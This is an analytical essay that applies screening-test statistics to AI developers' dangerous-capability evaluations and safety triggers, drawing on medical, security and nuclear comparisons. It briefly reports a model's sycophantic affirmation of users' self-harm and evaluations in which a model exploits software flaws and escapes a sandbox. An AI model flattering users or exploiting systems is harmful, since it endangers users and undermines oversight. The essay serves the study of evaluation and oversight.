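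As in airport screening, the error costs and the rarity of targets favour different cut-offs. A missed crack can kill a planeload of passengers, whereas a false alarm takes a sound aircraft out of service, so the costs favour a lenient cut-off. But cracks are so rare that even a moderately strict cut-off can produce more false alarms than an airline can handle. Swets and colleagues found a few tentative mentions of the slope formula in the literature on materials testing, but no one using it to set a cut-off. They also found no published sign that anyone had acted on the Air Force's results. A 1991 study of eddy-current inspection of steam generators still found wide differences between technicians. For one typical fault, about a third of them had a sensitivity below 69% or above 93%.

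Confirmed positives are scarce in this field because the only reliable way to find out whether a specimen has a crack is to cut it up. The next group of inspectors then can't be tested on that specimen.

### What happens after an alarm, and who pays

Staff typically open a flagged bag, search it by hand and test it for traces of explosives, as *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes. This usually shows right away whether the bag is a threat, and the passenger loses some time. Because the second check is quick and far more accurate than the first, an airport can use a lenient cut-off, much as a bowel screening programme can when it has enough capacity for colonoscopies.

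Polygraph screening has no such second check. The National Research Council noted that doctors seldom screen for very rare conditions unless the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or a better test can follow it. The council therefore advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. But an unresolved investigation harms a loyal employee almost as much as a false accusation. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years.

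A false alarm usually does more harm when the person screened is an employee rather than an applicant. A rejected applicant has to look for another job, and the agency can usually hire someone else. An employee who fails may lose a career built on skills that are of little use elsewhere, and the agency loses someone it has spent years training. The National Research Council therefore thought it more reasonable to use a cut-off that flags more people when screening applicants, or when filling posts where a spy could do great damage. It gave no numbers for these trade-offs and advised against a formal cost-benefit calculation, because the evidence was weak and people disagree about how to weigh, for example, morale in a laboratory against a slightly better chance of catching a spy.

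Agencies can also limit the burden of screening by testing fewer people. The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At a flag rate of 3%, that would reduce the number of flagged employees from at least 600 to about 70. Each flagged employee would be no more likely to be a spy unless spies were more common in the smaller group. Narrowing the programme still makes sense if the remaining employees hold the most sensitive secrets, because missing a spy among them would do more harm.

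The people who set a cut-off in security screening see false alarms every week, as queues, grounded aircraft or suspended colleagues. They don't see the misses until one causes a disaster, and then other people bear most of the harm. This gives an agency a reason to drift towards a strict cut-off that flags few people, even if the agency would accept hundreds of false alarms to catch one spy. The low flag rates at the Department of Defense and the FBI are consistent with this drift, but they could also reflect a deliberate decision to use the polygraph mainly as a deterrent.

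## What do AI developers' triggers look like when read as screening tests?

On paper, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a rule or practice of acting before they are sure that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Their responses range from taking a closer look to applying a full set of stronger safeguards. Their incentives might instead favour strict triggers, which require stronger evidence. An AI developer has some of the same incentives as a security agency, because a false alarm causes it delays and frustrates its customers, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a miss.

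### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April 2026, is the newest listed on the company's *Frontier Safety* page. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To define one, staff trace the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, such as helping with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and identify the minimum capabilities it would need. Version 3.1 added lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe risks.

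Google DeepMind compares a new frontier model with these levels before its first external release. It reassesses a later version if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The main tests, called early warning evaluations, each target a specific threat. For each critical level the company also sets an *alert threshold*, designed to flag that a model may reach the level before the next assessment. An alert threshold can combine test results with expert opinion and other information, so it need not be a single score.

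The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level. The buffer slightly changes what the alert tests for, because the alert should go off if the model will cross the critical level before the next evaluation, even if it has not crossed yet. Bowel screening programmes face the same difficulty with polyps that are harmless on the day of the test but become cancers before the next one.

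The buffer's required size depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. Suppose successive versions of a model gain 5 points a month on some evaluation, and assessments are four months apart. A version 20 points below the critical level could have a successor at that level by the next assessment, so the alert threshold has to be at least 20 points below it. If progress becomes twice as fast, the company must either widen the buffer to 40 points or test every two months. The framework allows for both responses when progress makes the buffer inadequate.

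After a positive result, Google DeepMind must assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans will focus on safeguards, but the alert alone does not require them. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. If the company moves the threshold after every alert, however, the test may stop flagging models.

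The alert is therefore the first stage of a two-stage test, like the stool test that comes before a colonoscopy. A first stage that flags cases readily is sensible if the second is accurate and cheap. Google DeepMind's second stage is a further assessment by the company, which may involve outside experts and uses some of the same kinds of evidence as the first.

That second stage matters most, because a model that has reached none of the levels counts as acceptable for release. The framework does not clearly lean towards either error here. Google DeepMind describes its approach as proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". For misuse risks, it can also consider whether other companies already offer similar models with few safeguards, since its own release would then probably add little risk. In the expected-cost formula, this lowers the cost of a miss, because withholding the model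 would prevent less harm.

On the other hand, the company notes that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to bring out a model's abilities, and that its evaluations must therefore be conservative. If testers systematically get lower scores than a determined attacker would, a cut-off that looks lenient may be strict in practice.

The framework describes this process without giving a figure for any alert threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how lenient the alerts are. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is positive about the tracked levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

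### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's rule in 2025 required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold, and for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. In screening terms, this meant treating every model that lacked a convincing negative result, whereas a clinic normally treats a patient only after a positive result.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used a more mechanical rule, with evaluations specified in advance and a sixfold buffer below the threshold. The company dropped both in 2024, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It had concluded that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

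The rule had its first major test in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing it required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which includes filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model.

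In the system card for the model, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in evaluations, which can show that it has crossed one and usually have a higher bar. Using both divides the scores into three zones, and the company needs more evidence when a score falls in the middle one.

The most direct evaluation was an *uplift trial*, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. Participants, in groups of 8 to 10, each had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group using Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group using Claude Opus 4. Uplift, the ratio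 of a group's score to the control group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 scored 2.53, so it would have been cleared if Anthropic had applied these bounds strictly. But Anthropic judged the score too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. Its actual cut-off in this trial was therefore somewhere between 1.70, which it accepted as a negative result, and 2.53.

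The small groups are a good reason for this caution. Anthropic reports the scores as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13%. If these margins are standard deviations among nine participants per group, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. The interval for Sonnet 4 is about 1.2 to 2.5, which does not. A rule that cleared a model only if its whole interval was below 2.8 would have produced the decisions Anthropic made, although Anthropic did not describe its reasoning this way. If the margins are standard errors instead, the trial was too imprecise to clear either model.

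An uplift ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift ratio of almost 2.9, above the acceptable bound.

The table shows how both models did on five tests with published bounds.

| Test | Bounds set by Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
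| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Only the first virology task puts the two models in different zones, yet Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2. If one positive result had been enough, the questions with images would have flagged both models and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had also released under ASL-2. If all five tests had needed to be positive, neither model would have come close to being flagged.

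The decision therefore rested on an overall judgement that included Deloitte's expert assessment. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, but no significant increase from Sonnet 4. This assessment had no fixed bound. Anthropic also keeps some thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive. An outsider trying to find Anthropic's operating point would have the same problem as a researcher studying a radiologist who reads mammograms by eye, with only a few decisions to go on and no later diagnosis to compare them with.

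### Why Anthropic did not wait

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. Determining a model's status takes longer as it nears a threshold, so Anthropic applied the safeguards in the meantime and reserved the right to remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. In screening terms, this is a policy of treating every model that has not been cleared, which makes sense if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

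Several features of the decision limited the harm a false alarm could do. The filters initially covered only biological weapons, added moderate computing costs, and allowed exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic could withdraw the safeguards later, so a false alarm would not be permanent. It also wanted to practise using them before a model clearly needed them, so introducing them had some benefit even if Opus 4 was harmless. However, Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate requests.

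### Epoch AI's critique of the biology tests

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research organisation Epoch AI asked whether tests like these could support Anthropic's decision. They looked at eight AI companies' biological evaluations and found none published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

One of their objections concerns the bounds in the uplift trial. Anthropic did not explain where they came from, and the upper one may have been unreachable. The control group scored 25%, so an uplift of 5 would require a score of 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the highest possible uplift was 4. A cut-off that no model can reach is at the bottom-left corner of the ROC plot, where sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both zero. Anthropic also gave an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. With scores capped at 100%,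 this is also unreachable if it means a difference of 80 percentage points between the groups, but reachable if it means a score of 80%. Epoch AI notes that the card does not give the range of possible scores.

The objection applies only to ruling a capability in. It does not weaken the case for caution, because Anthropic needed only the lower bound to decide whether it could clear Opus 4.

Ho and Berg also argue that the standard question sets are poor evidence of danger. Models had quickly approached perfect scores on most of them, and outscoring human experts on a written test does not show that a model can help an amateur in a laboratory. A low score is more informative, since a model that does badly on the questions probably adds little risk. In screening terms, this is a test with high sensitivity and a high false-positive rate. Such a test can be useful for clearing models, but it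 clears few once nearly every new model scores above the cut-off.

Ho and Berg also found that the existing tests hardly measured hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment, which sceptics of the risk stress. Companies also have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work. Even so, Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating the safeguards. The evidence did not strongly suggest that Opus 4 could help amateurs build weapons, but it left the possibility open, which was enough to justify the safeguards under Anthropic's rule.

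Anthropic had conceded part of this in the system card. It described written uplift trials as much weaker than real-world evidence and said it was unsure how uplift in a trial translates into practice. Its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, and it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills. These concessions do not explain how the company arrived at 2.8 and 5.

### Anthropic's policy after the 2026 rewrite

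Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The policy no longer includes the default that governed Opus 4. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and it publishes a Risk Report on its models as a group every three to six months. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model evaluated under the new policy. *Section 2*, a summary of its system card, describes less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. If a trigger is an evaluation result fixed in advance, the policy has moved away from triggers.

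Anthropic's policy still contains capability thresholds, and one of them is partly numerical. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. These numbers define the condition being tested for, but not the test result that would count as positive. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

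A positive result also commits the company to less unilateral action than it once did. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company commits to delaying highly capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. This weighs the two kinds of error against each other, but the policy does not require a number for either.

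In practice, Anthropic still applies the cautious default to the weapons threshold at issue with Opus 4. Its policy now calls this threshold non-novel chemical and biological weapons production (CB-1), and the company plans to maintain or strengthen its ASL-3 protections there. In its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic reports that it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", which leaves open whether the model has them.

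The company can also vary the treatment, which here means the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

For the next threshold, CB-2, Anthropic did make a negative finding. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls below the threshold but considers the evidence thin. Perhaps fewer than ten experts took part in the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The Air Force inspectors who looked for cracks differed in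 how they read the same specimens, and three experts are too few to measure such differences.

The reviewers suspect that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, understated what the model could do. They estimate that the human participants had 2 to 10 times more resources than the model. Giving a model too few resources lowers its score, and so lowers the test's sensitivity at any given cut-off. The reviewers also object that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders access for other risks. People inside the company may not notice a false rule-out, so an independent check is more valuable after a rule-out than after a positive finding.

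### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, of which High and Critical are the most important. In February 2026, it released the first model it "treated as High capability" in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI chose this designation as a precaution, so, like Anthropic, it applied safeguards before settling whether the model needed them.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. Because the cut-off is a written description, OpenAI has to judge whether test results meet it.

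OpenAI made that judgement about GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before from expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all applications in which the model acted as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, the company announced that Astra did meet it, the first of its models to do so.

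The sequence again resembles a two-stage screening test. At the first stage, OpenAI used a lenient standard of evidence, and its immediate response was mostly reversible. A false alarm would have lost the company some weeks of work on one model. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, people might have spent those weeks running a Critical model under weaker controls. The second stage took 25 days and led to a firmer finding, which affected the public release.

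OpenAI took steps to avoid a false alarm. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A model might do well on it because its training data described the flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra built a working attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and another that took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

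This is stronger evidence than a written plan for a biological weapon, because an attack on software either works or fails. OpenAI was also reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who could check them. But confirming two flaws would not confirm the designation, because the first condition requires success against "many" critical systems and the published examples come from very few. A strict reader could have asked for more evidence, so OpenAI's decision to call the model Critical suggests that it preferred a false alarm to a miss, unless its unpublished results already justified the designation.

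A Critical finding requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it does not forbid release. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough and made the model broadly available, though it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might then have to review an action, while a task running through OpenAI's API would stop.

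These interruptions come from another screening test, for whether a single request is harmful. OpenAI publishes a figure close to this test's sensitivity. In a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can calculate this because it knows which test requests are disallowed, but it has no comparable set of models known to be Critical from which to calculate the sensitivity of its capability evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones, which would mean a better ROC curve and not just a different cut-off.

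### The figures that are missing

None of the three companies gives a sensitivity, a prior probability or an error-cost ratio for its triggers in the documents that set out these rules and decisions. Scotland's bowel screening programme doesn't state an error-cost ratio either, but its published results were enough to estimate the ratio earlier at 49 to 98. The same estimate can't be made for the AI triggers because nobody knows how many dangerous models a higher or lower trigger would have caught.

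A company could publish its own estimate of the probability that a model has crossed a threshold and say how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm, although more openness would not reveal the test's sensitivity. A company that has decided whether to release a model with stronger safeguards has already made both judgements, at least roughly. Anthropic's probabilistic model and its bounds for the uplift trial suggest that it has tried to do some of this internally.

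In the table, "not given" means that the information is missing from the source used for that developer: the account of risk assessment in Google DeepMind's framework, Anthropic's policy of July 2026, or OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September 2026.

| | Scottish bowel screening | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Bowel cancer | Critical Capability Level, reached now or before the next assessment | CB-1: significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Critical cyber capability |
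| What is scored | Haemoglobin in stool | Threat-specific tests, expert opinion and other information | Uplift trials, task scores and expert assessments (Opus 4) | Benchmarks and expert-led attacks on software |
| Cut-off | 80 micrograms per gram | Alert threshold; figure not given | Bounds on several tests plus overall judgement (Opus 4); no test fixed in advance since 2026 | Written description of the capability |
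| Response to a positive or unclear result | Colonoscopy | Closer assessment and a response plan | ASL-3 safeguards | Stricter internal controls if Critical cannot be ruled out; stronger safeguards before release if confirmed |
| Error favoured | Misses, compared with the common cut-off of 20 | False alarms at the alert; unclear at the final assessment | False alarms | False alarms |
| Sensitivity | 59% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
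| False-positive rate | 3.0% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Prevalence or prior probability | 0.23% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Error-cost ratio | Not stated; 49 to 98 implied | Not given | Not given | Not given |

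## What can be estimated when no model is a confirmed positive?

Scotland's bowel screening programme could estimate its sensitivity because 548 cancers were found after a negative result. An AI developer has no equivalent cases, so it has no data for most of the slope formula, and more testing of the same kind would not supply any.

### The slope formula term by term

The best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals [(1 − p)/p] × [C_alarm/C_miss].

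The ratio of error costs is a judgement even in medicine, so a developer without labelled positives can still state one. A clinic can estimate prevalence, p, by counting confirmed cases, but a developer has to judge p from how it trained the model, how the model compares with earlier ones and what experts think. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the odds against the capability are 99 to 1 or 9 to 1, so the required slope differs by a factor of 11.

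Models presumed negative can be used to estimate only the false-positive rate. The ROC curve, its slope and the area under it also depend on sensitivity, so they cannot be estimated without it.

Statisticians say that a quantity is not *identified* if different values of it would produce exactly the same data. This is worse than imprecision. England's bowel screening pilot found only 73 cancers, so its estimates were rough, but a larger pilot would have improved them. A larger collection of unlabelled AI models would not do the same for sensitivity. The share of models that an evaluation flags is

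flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

Suppose an evaluation with a known false-positive rate of 1% flags 20% of a very large number of models. This could happen if 20% of the models are dangerous and the sensitivity is 96%, or if 50% are dangerous and the sensitivity is 39%. Testing more models would not distinguish these cases, because the expected flag rate is 20% in both.

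### Failed evaluations, clean records and developers' designations

The most obvious evidence a developer already has for labelling its models is failed evaluations, in which a model tries a dangerous task and does not manage it. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it). Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, similarly argue that a score is an inference about capability and depends on a theory of what being capable means.

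In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. In one of their examples, from April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how excessively GPT-4o agreed with users. The model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

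A failed evaluation can still be strong evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates how strong. Suppose each trial draws out harmful behaviour with probability q₁ from a dangerous model and q₀ from an acceptable one. After n independent trials without harm, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

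[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, the odds fall to about 7% of their earlier value if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only to 77% if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. But a developer needs confirmed positives to measure q₁, the sensitivity of a single trial.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of absence as a statistical test of whether the model's success rate is below a stated limit. They find that several widely cited negative results come from too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. More trials would fix that, but they would still measure the success rate under only one set-up. Kaur points out that the rate can change with the elicitation procedure (how testers try to bring out the behaviour) or the scoring rule, even if the model stays the same.

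An absence of incidents is usually weaker evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance each year of causing harm that investigators trace back to it. A year without such harm multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.9, so a probability of 10% falls to 9.1%, and to 7.5% after three years. The chance of a traceable incident could be low because few people attempt an attack, attackers hide the tools they used, or safeguards stop them. In the last case, the clean record is evidence about the model with its safeguards, but the capability threshold concerns the model without them.

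Developers' designations are no better as a reference standard. Some mean only that the company could not rule out a capability, and firmer designations rest largely on the evaluations whose accuracy is in question. If a company called a model dangerous exactly when it scored above the trigger, the trigger would by definition have 100% sensitivity and no false positives.

A separate but fallible reference standard also causes errors. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* warns that ignoring its mistakes can make a new test look worse than it is. Suppose 100 of 200 people are ill, and the reference standard misses 20 of them but makes no other mistakes. A perfect new test would flag all 100 ill people, but the reference standard would count 20 of them among its 120 healthy people, so the new test would appear to have a false-positive rate of 17%. A new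 test that made the same 20 mistakes as the reference standard would appear perfect.

### Verification bias

*Verification bias* arises when a test result affects whether anyone checks the case against the reference standard. It is common in medicine because the reference standard may be invasive, risky or expensive. Checking people who seem healthy may be neither practical nor ethical, according to *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*.

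The bias can be large. The invented test at the start had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% among 10,000 people. Suppose the clinic checks all 2,300 people who test positive but only one in ten of those who test negative. It confirms 400 true positives and 1,900 false positives, and finds 10 missed cases and 760 true negatives. Among the people checked, sensitivity appears to be 98% and the false-positive rate 71%. If the clinic picked the negatives at random, it can correct both rates by counting each checked negative ten times. If it checked no negatives, sensitivity appears to be 100% and the clinic can't correct either rate.

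AI developers risk the same bias if they reserve their most thorough investigations for models with worrying scores. Any model they confirmed as dangerous would then be one that the evaluation had flagged, while dangerous models with low scores would stay among the presumed negatives. To limit the bias, a developer could investigate a few randomly chosen low-scoring models just as thoroughly.

### Twenty models below the cut-off

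Suppose a developer has 20 older models with no known serious harm, and none scores above the trigger. The estimated false-positive rate is zero, but 20 models cannot establish that. If the true rate is f and the models are independent, the probability of no alarms is (1 − f)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The trigger could therefore flag about one harmless model in seven, and the developer would still have a 5% chance of seeing no alarms. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 harmless models with no alarms, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. Asking each model more questions would measure its score more precisely but would not lower the bound, which depends on the number of models tested.

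Even 14% is optimistic, because a developer's models are related. They often share training data and methods, and one may be a modified version of another. A common approximation for the number of independent units that n related ones are worth is

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied it to nine language models that judged the same 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one.

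If the scores of the 20 older models were as strongly correlated as the errors in judging text, the models would count as about 2.4 independent models, and the upper bound would be 72%. With a correlation of 0.1, the upper bound would be 35%. These bounds are rough because the approximation was not designed for counts of zero, and scores on a test of dangerous capabilities may be more or less strongly correlated than errors in judging text.

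The 20 models also differ from the next one the developer will test. Newer models tend to be more capable, so a harmless new model will probably score higher than a harmless old one and be more likely to cause a false alarm.

Some of the presumed negatives might be dangerous. If the developer fixed the trigger beforehand, a dangerous model among the 20 is a miss that nobody noticed. If the developer instead sets the trigger just above the highest of the 20 scores, the error also affects later models. Suppose 19 harmless models score below 35 and a dangerous one scores 60. The developer then sets the trigger just above 60 instead of at about 35, and later models as dangerous as that one will pass.

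### Two kinds of dangerous model that fit the same data

Suppose harmless models average 30 points on an evaluation, with a standard deviation of 10, and the trigger is 55. The false-positive rate is then 0.6%, so 20 independent harmless models have an 88% chance of producing no alarms. The developer does not know how dangerous models would score, so the table compares two possibilities, both with a standard deviation of 10. The last row assumes a prior probability of 10% and an error-cost ratio of 9, which together make the required slope 1.

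| | Dangerous models average 75 | Dangerous models average 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no alarms among the 20 harmless models | 88% | 88% |
| Sensitivity at a trigger of 55 | 98% | 31% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity at a trigger of 70 | 69% | 2% |
| Best trigger | 52.5 | 40 |

The 20 scores all come from harmless models, so they give no evidence for one column over the other. A trigger of 55 is close to the best one if dangerous models average 75, but it misses more than two-thirds of them if they average 50.

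Testing presumed negatives also can't show a developer that its trigger is too strict. Raising the trigger from 55 to 70 doesn't change the results for the 20 models, because none is flagged at either threshold. The only harm is to sensitivity, which might fall from 31% to 2% without being detectable in these results. If a developer judged its trigger only by false alarms, a higher one would always look at least as good.

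### Setting a drug test's cut-off on untreated people

Companies developing protein drugs face a similar shortage of positives. Some patients' immune systems make antibodies against a protein drug, which can weaken the drug or cause a harmful reaction, so companies test trial participants' blood for these antibodies. Before the first trial, nobody has taken the drug, so nobody can have developed antibodies in response to it. The US drug regulator FDA's guidance *Immunogenicity Testing of Therapeutic Protein Products* (2019) explains how to set the cut-off from negative samples.

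The company collects blood samples from about 50 people who have never received the drug. At least two analysts test each sample on at least three days, so that the readings include ordinary variation between people and between days. The company then uses the Neyman-Pearson approach, placing the cut-off where about 5% of untreated samples would exceed it. If the readings follow a normal curve, the cut-off is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations.

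The regulator mainly wants to avoid a cut-off that is too high. One method in the guidance sets it low enough to give 90% confidence that the false-positive rate is *at least* 5%. A confirmatory test, with a false-positive rate of about 1%, then removes most of the false positives. By this standard, a trigger that flags none of 20 harmless AI models may well be set too high. With 20 independent models presumed harmless, a developer could get the same 90% confidence by flagging any score above the third highest. This would flag two of the 20 and, on average, one in seven new harmless models. That might be acceptable if a flag led only to a closer look.

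For positives, companies mostly use antibodies from animals injected with the drug. They add known amounts to blood samples and find the lowest concentration that the test reliably detects. The guidance calls this concentration the test's sensitivity, although it is not the share of true cases detected. The FDA used to recommend detecting 250 to 500 nanograms per millilitre, but lowered this to 100 after newer data suggested that such small amounts might be linked to clinical effects. It also warns that animal antibodies often bind unusually strongly to the drug, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is for patients. Developers who check an evaluation against AI models deliberately built to be dangerous could overestimate its sensitivity in the same way.

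The guidance also covers doubtful negatives. Some people have antibodies that react to a drug they have never taken, so companies must find those samples and leave them out when they calculate the cut-off. They must then recheck it on untreated people from the patient group, because illness can change the background readings. Samples that read far below the cut-off may be of little use as negative controls, and the same may be true of very weak AI models.

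A developer can copy the arithmetic more easily than these checks, because it has no second test that reliably finds dangerous models among its older ones. A new AI model may also differ from its predecessors in many ways besides the dangerous capability, whereas a patient is the same person before and after the first dose.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It cannot wait for a large sample of confirmed diversions before designing its inspections, so it sets the main parameters of those inspections by policy. In its Safeguards Glossary, the IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency usually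 sets a low false-alarm probability, such as 1%, to limit the false leads that inspectors must follow. When it samples stored items, it usually aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how thorough the check needs to be.

These choices determine how many items to inspect. The agency's formula is

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items in store, β is the accepted probability of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items someone would have to take to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 150 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, so D is 8. Inspectors need to check 38 containers for a 90% chance of detection, 13 for 50% and 5 for 20%. The formula assumes that checking a container always reveals whether its contents are missing. If the instruments can be wrong, the real chance of detection is lower.

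Inspectors also compare the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount they measure. If nothing is missing, the difference averages zero and varies only because of measurement error. If its standard deviation is 2 kg, an alarm level of 4.7 kg gives a false-alarm probability of 1%. If someone has removed 8 kg, the difference averages 8 kg and exceeds the alarm level 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 4 kg, the alarm level has to be 9.3 kg to keep the false-alarm probability at 1%, and the chance of detecting the same loss drops to 37%.

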